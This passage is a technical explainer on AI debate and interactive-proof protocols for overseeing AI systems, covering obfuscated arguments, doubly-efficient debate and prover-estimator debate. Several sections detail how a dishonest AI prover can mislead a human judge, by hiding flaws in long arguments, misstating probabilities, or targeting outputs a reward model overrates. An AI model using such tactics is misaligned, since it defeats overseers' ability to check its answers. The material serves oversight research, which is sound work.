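If the program halts, Alice can commit to the true table, which has no mistakes. If it never halts, every finite table that ends in a halting state has a mistake somewhere, and Bob can point to it. The judge never runs the program, so the method does not need it to halt on "no" instances, as strong HCH and market making do in Hubinger's proofs. This is the cross-examination argument for NEXP without the exponential limit on the table. (RE is also the class in MIP* = RE, a theorem about provers who share quantum entanglement.)

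When only Alice commits to a table, the game solves exactly the problems in RE, because a program can try every finite table and check all its entries. If Bob can commit to one too, the game also solves the problem of whether a program runs forever, which is outside RE. The halting problem is in RE, so if this problem were too, one could search for both kinds of confirmation at once and always find out whether a program halts, which no program can do.

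### Can a malicious player stall the game?

A commenter suggested that a malicious player could keep the judge from ever finishing if the judge has to accept every valid pointer, however long. No clever way of writing numbers would prevent this. Irving replied that the players may need unlimited time to prepare, but the judge's work stays within a fixed polynomial in the length of the question. Irving added that a malicious player cannot force an honest one to do much more work than an honest opponent would.

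The answer about the judge is right if following a pointer counts as one step. The claim about the honest player holds when the program halts and answers "no" after t steps. A table that ends in "yes" must then contain a mistake by about row t, and Bob can find it by running the program that far. But if the program never halts, Alice can copy the true run for as long as she likes before cheating, and the question sets no limit on how far Bob may have to run the program to find the mistake.

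### Storage and addresses

The commenter was right that written addresses cannot work for every table. A program that runs for 2 to the power 2ⁿ steps takes about 10³⁰⁸ steps when n = 10, and the number of a step has roughly a thousand bits. When n = 100, the number of a step has about 10³⁰ bits, which no polynomial-time judge could write down.

If every pointer had to be a string of polynomial length, the strong HCH construction would solve only problems in EXP, because each step creates a new cell that needs its own address. The debate version would be limited to NEXP. Going beyond these classes requires a trusted mechanism that holds the pointers for the judge. It must return the same text each time, move to the correct neighbour and prevent Alice from changing an entry after Bob has named it. The judge cannot check any of this by comparing addresses.

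The mechanism also needs unlimited storage, and Irving calls the construction silly because no computer has that. A person can still use pointers to work through a real book or database, where the storage is finite and the addresses are short. For problems that need the full power of R, the length of the computation is also an obstacle. The program with 10³⁰⁸ steps would need a chain of 10³⁰⁸ copies of H, and the idealised argument for imitative amplification guarantees a correct answer only after that many rounds of training.

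## Why a human judge calls for competing provers

Debate solves the problems in PSPACE, but so does a simpler arrangement with one AI system. In an interactive proof, a single prover, Alice, tries to convince a polynomial-time judge who can toss coins and ask her questions. If the right answer is "yes", she can persuade the judge with probability above 2/3. If it is "no", nothing she says persuades the judge with probability above 1/3, and repetition brings both error rates close to zero. In 1990 Adi Shamir proved that such proofs exist for exactly the problems in PSPACE, a theorem known as IP = PSPACE.

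A single-prover interactive proof seems preferable to debate. Its guarantee holds against every prover, including a malicious one with unlimited computing power, whereas a debate's verdict is reliable only if the debater defending the right answer plays well. Adding a second debater therefore needs a justification.

A judge can sometimes use random choices in place of an opposing prover. *The Random Oracle Hypothesis is False* (Chang, Chor and colleagues, 1992) gives the example of two networks with n nodes each. Alice claims that no relabelling of the nodes turns one network into the other. The judge secretly picks one of the two at random, shuffles its labels and asks Alice which one it was. She can always tell if her claim is true, but if it is false, the shuffled copy contains no trace of the judge's choice and she can only guess. A false claim therefore survives n rounds with probability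 1/2ⁿ.

Replacing Bob with a coin in the halving game works poorly because coin flips, like the random Bob in the prime-counting game, almost always miss the lie. Shamir's protocol avoids this by turning a lie about one hidden step into a lie that is detectable almost everywhere.

### Turning logic into polynomials

The method, *arithmetisation*, replaces a logical formula with a polynomial that has the same values at 0 and 1. Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Then "x and y" becomes xy, "not x" becomes 1 − x, and "x or y" becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals x + y − xy. The earlier formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y) becomes

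P(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − xy).

P equals 1 when one of x and y is 0 and the other is 1, and it equals 0 when both are 0 or both are 1. For other inputs, P can take values with no logical meaning. At x = 3 and y = 5, for example, it is (−7)(−14) = 98.

The judge can use these extra values to check a count. Suppose Alice claims that three of the four assignments make the formula true, when only two do. All arithmetic is modulo 101, which is prime, so the numbers from 0 to 100 form a *finite field*, in which one can add, subtract, multiply and divide.

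1. Alice has to send P(x, 0) + P(x, 1) as a polynomial in x. The true polynomial is x + (1 − x), which is 1 for every x. Its values at 0 and 1 add up to 2, so to support her claim she sends a false one, 1 + x.
2. The judge checks that its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3, and then picks a random number, say x = 3. Alice's polynomial gives 4 there, so she must now defend the claim that P(3, 0) + P(3, 1) = 4. The true sum is 1.
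3. Alice has to send P(3, y) as a polynomial in y. The true one is 3 − 11y + 6y². She sends 3 − 8y + 6y² instead, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 4.
4. The judge checks this sum too and picks another random number, say y = 5. Alice's polynomial gives 113, which is 12 modulo 101. The judge computes P(3, 5) from the formula, gets 98, and rejects.

Alice could have escaped detection only if one of her false polynomials agreed with the true one at the judge's random number. The judge accepts only polynomials of degree two or less here, and two different ones agree at no more than two points. Her chance is therefore at most 2/101 in each round, or about 4% in total. A larger field makes this chance negligible, even with hundreds of variables.

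As in the halving game, Alice splits her claim and the judge follows up one part of it. But here the judge follows up at a third point, x = 3, instead of choosing between x = 0 and x = 1. The value at x = 3 depends on both halves, so a lie about either one shows up there.

Lund, Fortnow, Karloff and Nisan introduced this way of checking counts, and Shamir extended it to TQBF. "For all x" becomes the product of the values at x = 0 and x = 1, and "for some y" combines the two values as "or" does. In ∀x ∃y (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ ¬y), the part from ∃y onwards becomes 1 − x + x². This is 1 at both x = 0 and x = 1, so the product is 1 and the statement is true. Each quantifier can double the degree, so after a hundred quantifiers the polynomials could be far too long to send. Shamir's protocol keeps them short with extra steps that replace x² with x, which has the same values at 0 and 1.

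### When the formula asks for an opinion

In such a protocol, Alice does nearly all the computation. Aaronson and Wigderson point out in *Algebrization* that the judge uses the formula only in the last step, to evaluate it at a random point. That step fails if the formula contains a person's opinion.

Suppose a company wants a summary of a drug trial. Let x be 1 if the summary mentions side effects and 0 otherwise, let y be 1 if it fits on one page and 0 otherwise, and let A(x, y) be 1 if an expert would approve of it and 0 otherwise. A is an oracle because we can ask the expert questions but have no formula for the answers. At the end of the protocol, the judge needs A(3, 5). The expert can give an opinion on the four kinds of summary where x and y are each 0 or 1, but no summary has x = 3 and y = 5.

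The missing number exists in a sense. If the expert approves of everything except a long summary that omits the side effects, the simplest polynomial that matches these opinions is x + y − xy. Its value at (3, 5) is −7, or 94 modulo 101. That value depends on all four opinions. If the expert approved of that summary too, the polynomial would be 1 everywhere. With 100 yes-or-no features there would be 2¹⁰⁰ opinions to collect, and changing any one of them would almost always change the value at a random point. Alice could do the calculation, but the judge could not check it.

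No cleverer protocol can avoid this difficulty for oracles in general. Chang and colleagues prove that if the oracle's answers are random and everyone can consult it, then with probability 1 some problem in PSPACE has no interactive proof. That problem is to decide whether the oracle answers "yes" to an odd number of the strings of length n. A program with little memory can solve it by asking about the strings one at a time and remembering only whether the count so far is odd.

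A polynomial-time judge cannot ask about most of the strings. If n = 100 and the judge asks a million questions, there is a string it asks about with probability below 1 in 10²³. Changing the oracle's answer on this string alone would switch the right verdict from "yes" to "no". Alice could still answer as she did before the change, and the judge would almost never notice. So if the judge accepted with probability above 2/3 before the change, it would still accept with probability above 1/3 afterward, when that probability should be below 1/3.

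Chang and colleagues prove the same for some problems in coNP, the class of problems whose no-answers have short proofs. Typical coNP claims are that no input makes a program misbehave, or that an expert would not object to any of its possible outputs. An opponent can refute such a claim with one example, which the judge would otherwise have to find alone.

A result *relativises* if it remains true when every party has access to the same oracle. In 1975 Baker, Gill and Solovay constructed one oracle that makes P and NP equal and another that makes them different, so no argument that relativises can settle P versus NP. Theorists therefore welcomed arithmetisation, which does not relativise, but this property is a drawback when the judge is a person.

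AISI's alignment team proposes, as a heuristic, that a result about interactive proofs has to relativise to be relevant to AI safety. People can answer questions, but nobody can write down a circuit for their answers and extend it to a finite field. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) takes this heuristic as its starting point. The team says it has not defined exactly which results count as non-relativising, and it would welcome an exception because non-relativising techniques are often stronger. The heuristic applies only where human judgement sets the standard. If an algorithm can check the answers, developers can train a model to prove its own answers correct, and one prover may be enough.

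Relativising to a shared oracle is also not sufficient, because AI systems may have intuitions of their own that the judge cannot consult. A shared oracle can represent human intuition, including its limits, since everyone has the same access to it, but modelling the AI systems' intuitions takes a second oracle.

### Debate with an oracle

Debate meets the requirement because, for every oracle A, debates in which the judge H can consult A solve exactly the problems that a program can decide with polynomial memory and access to A. Both halves of the earlier proof still hold when H can consult A.

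- *Debate solves all of these problems.* The halving game narrows the dispute to a single step in the same way whatever the steps do. If the disputed step is a question to the oracle, H asks that question and compares the answer with Alice's claim.
- *Debate solves no others.* When H consults the oracle, the backtracking search does so too, and it still needs only polynomial memory.

The proof through TQBF needs a different complete problem, because the truth of an ordinary quantified formula does not depend on the oracle, so TQBF is no longer complete in general. Fortnow's *The Role of Relativization in Complexity Theory* gives one that uses formulas in which each clause may contain three ordinary variables and one term of the form A(x₁, …, xₖ). Deciding whether such a formula is true is complete for PSPACE with the oracle A, and the translation into formulas does not need the oracle. The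 players pick values for the variables as before, and H consults the oracle to evaluate the finished formula.

All this assumes that questions to the oracle have polynomial length. Some definitions let a PSPACE program write questions on a separate tape that does not count towards its memory. The program could then ask exponentially long questions, which H would not have time to write, and the equivalence would fail. Fortnow discusses the choice at length, as do Aaronson and Wigderson, because neither convention suits every theorem. The polynomial limit is natural for a human judge, who has to read the question.

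The halving game also relativises when a coin replaces Bob. Chang and colleagues prove that one prover is enough for PSPACE with any oracle, if an acceptance probability just above 1/2 counts as "yes" and one just below 1/2 counts as "no". The two probabilities may be exponentially close, so the judge could not tell them apart in practice.

### Colluding provers and competing provers

The same contrast appears at higher classes. In 1988 Ben-Or, Goldwasser, Kilian and Wigderson proposed questioning several provers who cannot communicate with each other. Babai, Fortnow and Lund then proved that such proof systems decide exactly the problems in NEXP, a result written MIP = NEXP. The provers may all be dishonest and agree on a plan beforehand.

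The Babai–Fortnow–Lund protocol also concerns an exponentially large table, such as a satisfying assignment in Succinct-SAT. If the judge checked one random clause, a table that violated only one of 2¹⁰⁰ clauses would almost certainly pass. The provers must therefore extend the table to a low-degree polynomial, and the judge checks all the clauses at once, as in the count above. The judge can ask one prover for isolated values of the polynomial, and because the provers are in separate rooms, that prover cannot adapt its answers to the rest of the conversation. Further tests check that these values come from a low-degree polynomial.

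Cross-examination gets the same independence by using frozen copies of one debater, but it doesn't need polynomials because the opponent names the broken clause. This difference matters once an oracle is involved. According to Chang and colleagues, separated provers cannot cover all of NEXP for almost all oracles. Fortnow describes an oracle for which they cannot even cover all of coNP.

We can show that cross-examination relativises by using a NEXP-complete problem that Aaronson and Wigderson adapt to oracles. The problem is to decide whether some exponentially large table passes a short check at every input, where the check may look up entries in the table and query the oracle. The earlier proof for Succinct-SAT still works, except that the judge also queries the oracle when running the check at the input Bob names. This again assumes questions of polynomial length.

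Zhengfeng Ji and colleagues proved the result at the top of the scale, MIP* = RE, in 2020. The provers again cannot communicate, but they share entangled quantum particles, which let them give correlated answers. This proof also encodes computations in finite fields and does not relativise. Competing debaters reach RE with pointers into a table of any size.

| Class | Provers who may all be dishonest | Competing provers, with any oracle |
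|---|---|---|
| PSPACE | One | Two |
| NEXP | Two who cannot communicate | Two, with cross-examination |
| RE | Two who cannot communicate but share entangled particles | Two, with pointers |

The protocols in the middle column protect the judge from every strategy, including collusion, while those in the right column rely on the provers competing and playing well. Chen and colleagues doubt that this is realistic, because debate needs two models with equal abilities and the right incentives, at least one of which is truthful.

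### Single-prover proofs that consult an oracle

Chen and colleagues (ICML 2026) therefore look for conditions under which one prover is enough even with an oracle. Some condition is necessary, because no general method can save the judge much work when a computation consults a random oracle, as Barbara, Chiesa and Guan proved in *Relativized Succinct Arguments in the ROM Do Not Exist* (2024). For some computations of t steps, the judge must query the oracle a number of times proportional to t, which is no better than running the computation. This is true even if the protocol is interactive and only has to resist provers with limited computing power.

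In the setting of Chen and colleagues, the judge has a circuit describing the computation, which makes ℓ oracle queries, but the judge can make only some of those queries. An honest Alice can run the circuit in polynomial time.

The first condition is that the computation tolerates some wrong answers. A circuit is ε-robust if its output stays the same, on every input, when up to a fraction ε of the oracle's answers change. If an altered answer leads to different questions later on, the circuit continues with those questions. Their simplest protocol has four steps:

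1. Alice runs the circuit and lists all ℓ questions and answers.
2. She sends the judge a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list, made with a hash tree. She can later reveal any entry and prove that it was on the list.
3. She proves that the circuit accepts if the answers are those on the list.
4. The judge picks 2/ε entries at random, asks Alice to reveal them, and puts the same questions to the oracle. One wrong answer is enough for rejection.

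The third step can use arithmetisation because it no longer involves the oracle. Once the answers are listed, the rest is an ordinary computation, and a method by Joe Kilian gives a very short proof of it.

Suppose the circuit asks a million questions and ε is 1%. The judge checks 200 entries. If more than 1% of the list is wrong, the probability that all 200 checks pass is at most 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. If at most 1% is wrong, the output is still correct because the circuit is robust.

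Chen and colleagues prove four theorems. In the table, n is the length of the input, D is the depth of the circuit (its longest chain of gates), and d is the number of levels of questions when later questions depend on earlier answers. The first two protocols accept a false claim with probability at most 1/2^σ, where the judge chooses σ. The figures omit constants, logarithmic factors, the length of the questions and the overhead of the cryptography.

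| Condition | Secure against | Questions to the oracle | Rounds | Judge's running time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε-robust, no question depends on an earlier answer | Every prover | σ/ε | D | σ(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, d levels of questions | Every prover | σd/ε | dD | σd(εℓD + 1/ε + n) |
| ε-robust, any order of questions | Polynomial-time provers | 1/ε | Constant | 1/ε + n |
| Low-degree oracle | Polynomial-time provers | 1 | log n | n |

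The third row is the protocol just described, for which the theorem guarantees an error of at most 1/2. The first two protocols use no cryptography, so even unlimited computing power does not help Alice cheat. But without the fingerprint, the judge also has to verify that the circuit would have asked the questions Alice reports. When the questions come in levels, Alice sends a checksum for each level at the start, which prevents her from switching between similar lists. The judge then checks the levels from last to first, with a separate proof for each.

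The second condition concerns the oracle rather than the computation. Aaronson and Wigderson had shown that IP = PSPACE still holds if the judge can query a low-degree extension of the oracle, a polynomial of low degree that matches the oracle's answers and is also defined at the other points of the field. The judge then queries the value that the last step requires. The fourth theorem uses this idea so that the judge needs only one query.

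Alice commits to two polynomials, G and F, where G(i) is the i-th question and F(i) is its answer. She proves that the circuit accepts with these questions and answers. The judge then picks a random point u in the field, asks Alice for G(u) and F(u), and checks with the oracle that F(u) is the right answer to G(u). If F is wrong anywhere, it is wrong at almost every point, so one check is enough.

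### Does human judgement meet either condition?

The low-degree condition does not fit a person. The judge's one question, G(u), is a random element of the field, like the summary with x = 3 and y = 5, and is almost never a question that the circuit asked. Chen and colleagues assume that the oracle can answer it. They have in mind a database such as the web, which can be extended to a polynomial. But computing the extension at a random point generally requires reading the whole database, so the judge would need someone trustworthy to do that.

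A company could replace the person with a reward model that predicts the person's ratings. A reward model is a program whose code is known, so ordinary interactive proofs apply to it without any special condition on the oracle. But these proofs would establish only what the model predicts, and Alice could look for outputs that the model rates highly and the person would not.

The robustness condition is more plausible. Chen and colleagues argue that people make mistakes anyway, so a result that depends on a handful of their answers would not mean much. This is reasonable for a task such as estimating whether most users approve of a model's replies. Even then, the condition has to hold on every input, so it is realistic only if borderline cases do not arise. If the pass mark is 50% and a model gets 50.1%, changing 1% of the answers can change the result.

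Many oversight tasks are not like this. In the paper's first example, an AI system writes a long legal contract in which every passage has to be right. Suppose the contract has 1,000 passages and an expert's opinion of one reveals nothing about the others. A single wrong answer can change the verdict, so ε must be below 1/1,000, and the judge may as well ask about every passage.

A better protocol with one prover would hardly help. Suppose the judge accepts a perfect contract with probability at least 2/3 but asks about fewer than a third of the passages. If one passage, chosen at random, has a flaw and Alice behaves as though it did not, the judge finds the flaw with probability below 1/3, and so still accepts with probability above 1/3. In a debate, Bob names the flawed passage and the expert reads only that one.

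Chen and colleagues suggest making tasks robust through redundancy, such as rephrasing a question or taking the majority answer from several people. This helps against scattered mistakes, but a dishonest Alice can choose where to put the false answers. If nine experts judge each of 1,000 passages, she can hide one flaw by falsifying only five of the 9,000 answers. So ε must be below 5/9,000, and the judge has to check more than 3,600 answers, compared with only 1,000 if one expert is asked about every passage.

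Redundancy would work better if each flaw affected many answers. If each expert were asked whether a random half of the contract contains any mistake, a single bad passage would change about half the answers. But every expert would have to read 500 passages without missing a mistake. Chen and colleagues leave open how to turn redundancy into a general method, and which realistic tasks are robust enough for their protocols.

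The protocols also treat the expert as a fixed function whose answers Alice can look up, but in practice she might have to predict them. If she is honest and predicts 99% of the answers correctly, she passes all 200 checks in the earlier example only about 13% of the time. The judge could allow a few mismatches, but the theorems do not cover that version.

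## Honest players with limited computing power

In the class results, the judge has very little to do. Brown-Cohen and colleagues show that it can even decide after reading a number of bits proportional to log n. But the honest player may have to search an exponentially large tree, which real AI systems cannot do. Their limits are more serious because they don't affect both players equally, since it is often much easier to construct a false argument than to find the flaw in it.

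In a simple example from Barnes and colleagues, the players debate whether any string of bits passes a certain test. The honest player has a general argument that such a string must exist but cannot find one. The dishonest player says that no string starting with 0 passes and that no string starting with 1 passes. At least one of these claims is false, but the honest player can only guess which to dispute, and has to guess again at each later bit. If the strings have 100 bits and exactly one passes, the honest player reaches it with probability 1/2¹⁰⁰. If any guess is wrong, the debate ends at a string that fails the test, as the dishonest player claimed.

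A good estimate does not solve the problem. In another example, both players can count exactly within small blocks but can only estimate the count over longer ranges. They happen to know that one long range, made up of 1,024 blocks, contains exactly 50,000 items. The dishonest player claims that it contains 50,008. The players' estimates for the two halves are 24,900 and 25,060, which add up to 48 less than the claim. The dishonest player adds 24 to each and presents 24,924 and 25,084 as exact counts. The honest player knows that the total is 8 too high but not which half to dispute.

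Each further split halves the average excess per block. After ten halvings it is 8/1,024 of an item, so if the estimates are accurate enough for short ranges, the claimed count for the last block is probably correct. Barnes and colleagues explain that if the argument contains about k errors, each guess rules out catching half of them, so after many more than log₂ k guesses there is probably no error left to catch.

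### Obfuscated arguments

Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem in their December 2020 post *Debate update*. An obfuscated argument is long and has only a few flawed steps. Both players know the conclusion is wrong, but neither knows where the flaws are.

A liar can build such an argument without knowing where it fails. Suppose Alice wants to defend a false statement F. She picks a statement X that neither player can settle and that seems about 50% likely to be true. She then makes two claims:

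- X is true.
- If X is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these is false, and it depends on X. Suppose Bob disputes the claim that X is true. Alice picks another uncertain statement, Y, and makes two more claims:

- If Y is true, then X is true.
- If "Y implies X" is true, then X is true.

Together these imply X. If X is false, exactly one of them is false, and it depends on Y. Alice can split any other claim in the same way.

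After 20 rounds, the full argument would have 2²⁰ claims at the bottom, exactly one of them false. Alice has to write only the claims along the path that the debate follows. Bob has to guess which half to dispute in each round, so he reaches the false claim with probability 1/2²⁰, about one in a million. He would need about 727,000 debates for an even chance of finding it at least once.

The judge cannot simply distrust long arguments, because a correct argument may also be long and depend on every step. A dishonest opponent can then claim that it must contain an error that neither player can find. Whether or not the argument is flawed, the judge sees a long argument, a disagreement about how likely it is to contain a flaw, and a single step that is almost always correct.

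Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. The honest player says that the number has prime factors because a fast test shows it is not prime, and gives a proof that the test works. The dishonest player picks a number X and claims that no prime factor is below X and none is above it. The honest player knows that one of these claims is false but not which one, since a player who could always tell would be able to factor the number. The dishonest player can reply that the proof of the test also has a mistake somewhere. Barnes and Christiano expect that a judge could handle this case, because the honest player can explain that a mistake in the proof would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048.

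They found no such difference in their physics debates. For every physics problem they studied, it seemed possible to build an obfuscated argument that looked like an honest one. The honest arguments were long too, with two of them reaching about 30 claims each before even half of the argument was written out. The judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a claim to favour the honest side. However, the team had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments.

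Amplification has a similar weakness, since a person may split a question into subquestions that the model cannot answer. Barnes explains in a comment that one cannot always distinguish such a tree from a sound one without checking all of it.

### When the steps are random

The halving game has a different problem if the computation involves chance. Suppose a program tosses 100 fair coins and answers "yes" if at least 70 land heads. This happens about once in 25,000 runs, so the right answer is "no". Alice claims that there were 70 heads, 35 of them in the first 50 tosses. Whichever half Bob disputes, she can describe tosses that add up to her count. The debate ends with a single toss, perhaps one that raised the count from 34 to 35. A fair coin lands heads half the time, so the judge finds nothing wrong. More computing power would not help Bob, because only the total is suspicious and the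 judge never checks more than one toss.

Human judgement is also partly random, since experts disagree and one expert may give different answers on different days. A liar can exploit this by misstating probabilities slightly. Suppose a contract has 1,000 passages, each of which a reviewer would approve with probability 99.9%. If the reviews are independent, the probability that all the passages pass is 37%. If Alice claims the approval rate is 99.99%, that probability appears to be 90%. To tell the two rates apart, the judge would need thousands of reviews of a single passage.

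### Doubly-efficient debate

Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and Georgios Piliouras address both problems in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2024. In a doubly-efficient debate, the judge does little work and the honest player needs to do little more than run the original computation, while the dishonest player may have unlimited computing power.

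The computation is a program M that runs for T steps and can query an oracle representing human judgement. The players can query the oracle too, because they are assumed to be able to predict what people would say. Real people answer only the judge's queries, so only those count towards the human supervision required.

If the oracle always gives the same answer to the same question, a very simple protocol works:

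1. Alice writes out every step of M, including the answers she predicts people would give.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge reads the earlier entries that this step depends on and checks it, asking a person at most one question.

Alice has to write out the whole argument in steps that a person could judge, so she cannot hide a flaw in a part she never writes down. The transcript may be too long for the judge to read, but Bob can check all of it, and he can find a wrong step by running M himself.

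The halving game also works here without cross-examination. Bob reruns the disputed stretch in each round, which takes about 2T steps in total because the stretch halves each time. The judge has to read complete states of the program, so this version suits programs that use little memory.

For random steps, the players go through M together. At each step:

1. Alice states the probability p that the result is 1, given the earlier results.
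2. Alice and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the two numbers and keep only the part after the decimal point. The result of the step is 1 if this is at most p, and 0 otherwise.
3. Bob can stop the debate if he thinks p is wrong. The judge then samples many human answers to the question. Alice loses if p is too far from the share of "yes" answers, and Bob loses if it is close enough.

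If Bob never stops the debate, the result of the last step decides it.

The second step prevents Alice from choosing the random result. If she picks 0.8 and Bob picks 0.5, the sum is 1.3 and they keep the fractional part, 0.3. As long as one player picks at random, the result is random whatever the other does. In the coin example, Alice would now get 70 heads only about once in 25,000 debates. Separate copies of the players supply the numbers, so neither choice can depend on the other.

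The paper describes a review of research on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out a study and predicts that three quarters of experts would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks experts about this one study. Alice wins if the share who see the flaw is close enough to three quarters.

Small errors in p can still add up over many steps, so the theorem needs a stability condition. M is *K-Lipschitz* if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most δ always changes the probability that M answers "yes" by less than Kδ. For the contract, K is about 1,000, because a small change in the approval rate changes the outcome's probability about 1,000 times as much. A majority vote is much more stable. If 90% of reviewers would say "yes", the result of a large poll hardly changes until that share falls close to 50%, so K is only about 2.5.

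In the table, S is the memory that M uses and l is the length of a question to a person. The bounds omit constant factors.

| Setting | Honest player's work | Judge's work | Questions to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed answers, halving | T log T | S log T | constant |
| Fixed answers, full transcript | T log T | l log T | constant |
| Random answers, K-Lipschitz program | K²T log T | K² + l log T | K² |

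With fixed answers, the honest player always wins. With random answers, Alice wins with probability at least 3/5 if "yes" is correct and at most 2/5 if it is not, and repeating the debate makes errors rarer. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras verified a slightly different version of the protocol for random answers with the proof checker Lean.

The number of questions can be large even when it is constant. The protocol's formula for the judge's sample gives about 20 million human answers when K = 1, though a practical version might need far fewer because the proof uses generous margins. The growth with K is harder to avoid. The number of questions grows as K², so the theorem saves human work only if K grows more slowly than the square root of T. A contract in which every passage has to be right does not meet this condition, even though legal drafting is the paper's opening example. One question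 would be enough only if reviewers never varied in their answers.

### Which problems remain

These protocols lose most of the power that debate has with unlimited players. Suppose both honest players run in polynomial time. Running honest Alice against honest Bob then reveals the right answer, because honest Alice beats every opponent if the answer is "yes" and honest Bob does if it is "no". So the debate can solve only problems that a polynomial-time program could solve by consulting the oracle itself. These problems form the class P with that oracle if the oracle's answers are fixed, and BPP with that oracle if they are random. BPP is the version of P that allows random choices and a small chance of error.

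Debate can do more if Alice starts by announcing a *witness*, such as a solution to a puzzle or a plan with a justification for each part. The players then debate a program M that checks the witness. If the oracle's answers are fixed, the protocols above cover every problem in NP with the oracle. If the oracle's answers are random, the protocol covers problems in MA, as long as the checking program is stable. MA contains the problems whose yes-answers have short proofs that a randomised polynomial-time program can check. The argument about running the two honest players shows that debates with a witness cannot go beyond these classes.

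Barnes and Christiano had already concluded in 2020 that one can trust only conclusions in MA if the debaters run in polynomial time. A commenter had suggested that both players write out their full arguments before the debate, so that each could look for flaws in the other's. Barnes and Christiano replied that this works, but only for arguments short enough for the players to write down.

So competition no longer enlarges the class of problems beyond what one prover could demonstrate to a patient judge. It does reduce the number of questions people must answer, from up to T to a few. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) proves that a debate with an efficient honest opponent can be turned into a protocol with a single prover. One way is for the judge to play Bob's part, but the judge must then do all of Bob's work, and people must answer the questions whose answers Bob would have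 predicted.

Barnes and Christiano regard the limit as a serious obstacle in practice. An expert can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer but unable to write an argument that a layperson could check step by step. This confidence may come from experience with many similar cases, and a trained model may have learned its concepts in the same way.

### Modelling a machine's intuition

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* does not model this kind of knowledge, since its only oracle is human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a follow-up post from 2024, adds a second oracle for what the models have learned. This second oracle can answer "yes", "no" or "I don't know". It can answer every question that the human oracle can, and some that people cannot. A program can reproduce each of the second oracle's answers in a longer series of steps that people could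 judge.

Suppose a model solves a problem in 1,000 intuitive steps, each of which expands into 1,000 steps that people could judge. A full transcript would have a million steps. In one possible protocol, Alice writes only the 1,000 intuitive steps, Bob disputes one, and Alice expands that one, for a total of 2,000 written steps.

This fails because Alice can include questions to which the second oracle answers "I don't know". For example, she can divide the possible factors of a large number into 1,000 intervals and claim, for each interval, that it contains no factor. Bob may know from a fast test that the number is not prime, but he does not know which claim is false. In the worst case he has to expand all of them, which again takes the full million steps.

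The post suggests letting Bob test whether Alice could know where a number's factors lie. Bob multiplies two large primes he has chosen and asks a fresh copy of Alice which intervals contain them. If the copy cannot say, this suggests that Alice's claims about the original number are also guesses. Bob can check the copy's answer because he already knows the factors, which serve as his *trapdoor*. The copy must be unable to tell his number from one that might come up in a real debate.

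For some puzzles, Bob cannot make a trapdoor. Suppose a puzzle gives a string x and asks for a string w such that hashing the two together produces a fixed output. If the hash function is cryptographic, nobody can feasibly reverse it, and making up such a puzzle with a known solution is as hard as solving one. It would be easy if Bob could choose the output, because he could pick w first and then compute the hash.

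A commenter asked why the copy of Alice could not answer "I don't know". The reply was that this answer would count against her only if Bob's question were about as hard as the original one, and that nobody had found a useful way to formalise this similarity.

### Prover-estimator debate

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) drops the requirement that Bob find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the argument into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong.

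Before the first round, Alice answers the question and Bob gives a probability that the answer is "yes". Each round then goes as follows:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
2. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn. A trusted random draw makes the subclaim "true" with that probability, and Bob's later estimates can depend on the earlier draws.
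3. The draws determine whether the current claim comes out true. Alice wins or loses the difference between this result and Bob's probability for the claim.
4. Alice picks the subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, a person's judgement replaces the draws.

Suppose Bob gives a claim a probability of 60% and Alice says this is too low. She gains 0.4 if the claim is true and loses 0.6 if it is false, and Bob's payoff is the opposite. If 60% is correct, her average gain is zero. She profits on average only if she can tell in which direction Bob is wrong.

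In the earlier example, Alice defends the false statement F with the claims "X is true" and "if X is true, then F is true". Bob gives F a probability of 0% and X a probability of 50%. He gives the second claim 0% if the draw makes X true and 100% if it makes X false, so F always comes out false, which matches his estimate. Alice can challenge his estimate for X, but she does not know whether X is true either, so on average she gains nothing. In ordinary debate, Bob would lose if he could not find the flaw, even if Alice could not find it either.

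A dishonest Bob might give false estimates for a true claim and keep them consistent from round to round. But eventually he must either contradict an earlier estimate or face a person's judgement. The stakes rise each round, so an honest Alice then wins more than she lost in all earlier rounds combined.

Alice also receives a small reward at the start, worth 1/n, if a draw based on Bob's first probability agrees with her answer. Here n is the length of the question, and the full argument that a person could judge has length up to nᶜ. The main theorem has two parts:

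- With a suitable way to split up the problem, an honest Alice earns at least (1 − ε)/n on average against any Bob, on all but a small share of questions.
- For every strategy of Alice's, there is a Bob who limits her average payoff to 1/n times the share of questions she answers correctly, plus a small amount η.

The bound on Alice's payoff rises with the number of questions she answers correctly. If almost every question can be split up in a suitable way, and Bob always plays his best response to Alice's strategy, her best strategy answers more than a fraction 1 − 4ε of the questions correctly. Developers need about n debates to get a useful training signal, whereas they might need nᶜ if Bob picked subclaims at random in an ordinary recursive debate.

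The constants in the theorem's bound on Bob's effort are enormous, although the theorem describes his effort as comparable to Alice's. His strategy may use Alice's about q × 2^(2q) × nd²/η² times, where d is the number of rounds and q is the number of subclaims. The theorem sets q at about c(8/ε)^c, which does not grow with n. For Alice to be right on 90% of questions, ε must be 0.025. If the full argument has length n², q is then about 200,000, and the bound contains a factor of about 2^400,000. The proof also constructs Bob by a procedure that needs the true answers, so it shows that he exists but not how to train him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether Bob needs to be so large.

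### The assumptions that exclude obfuscation

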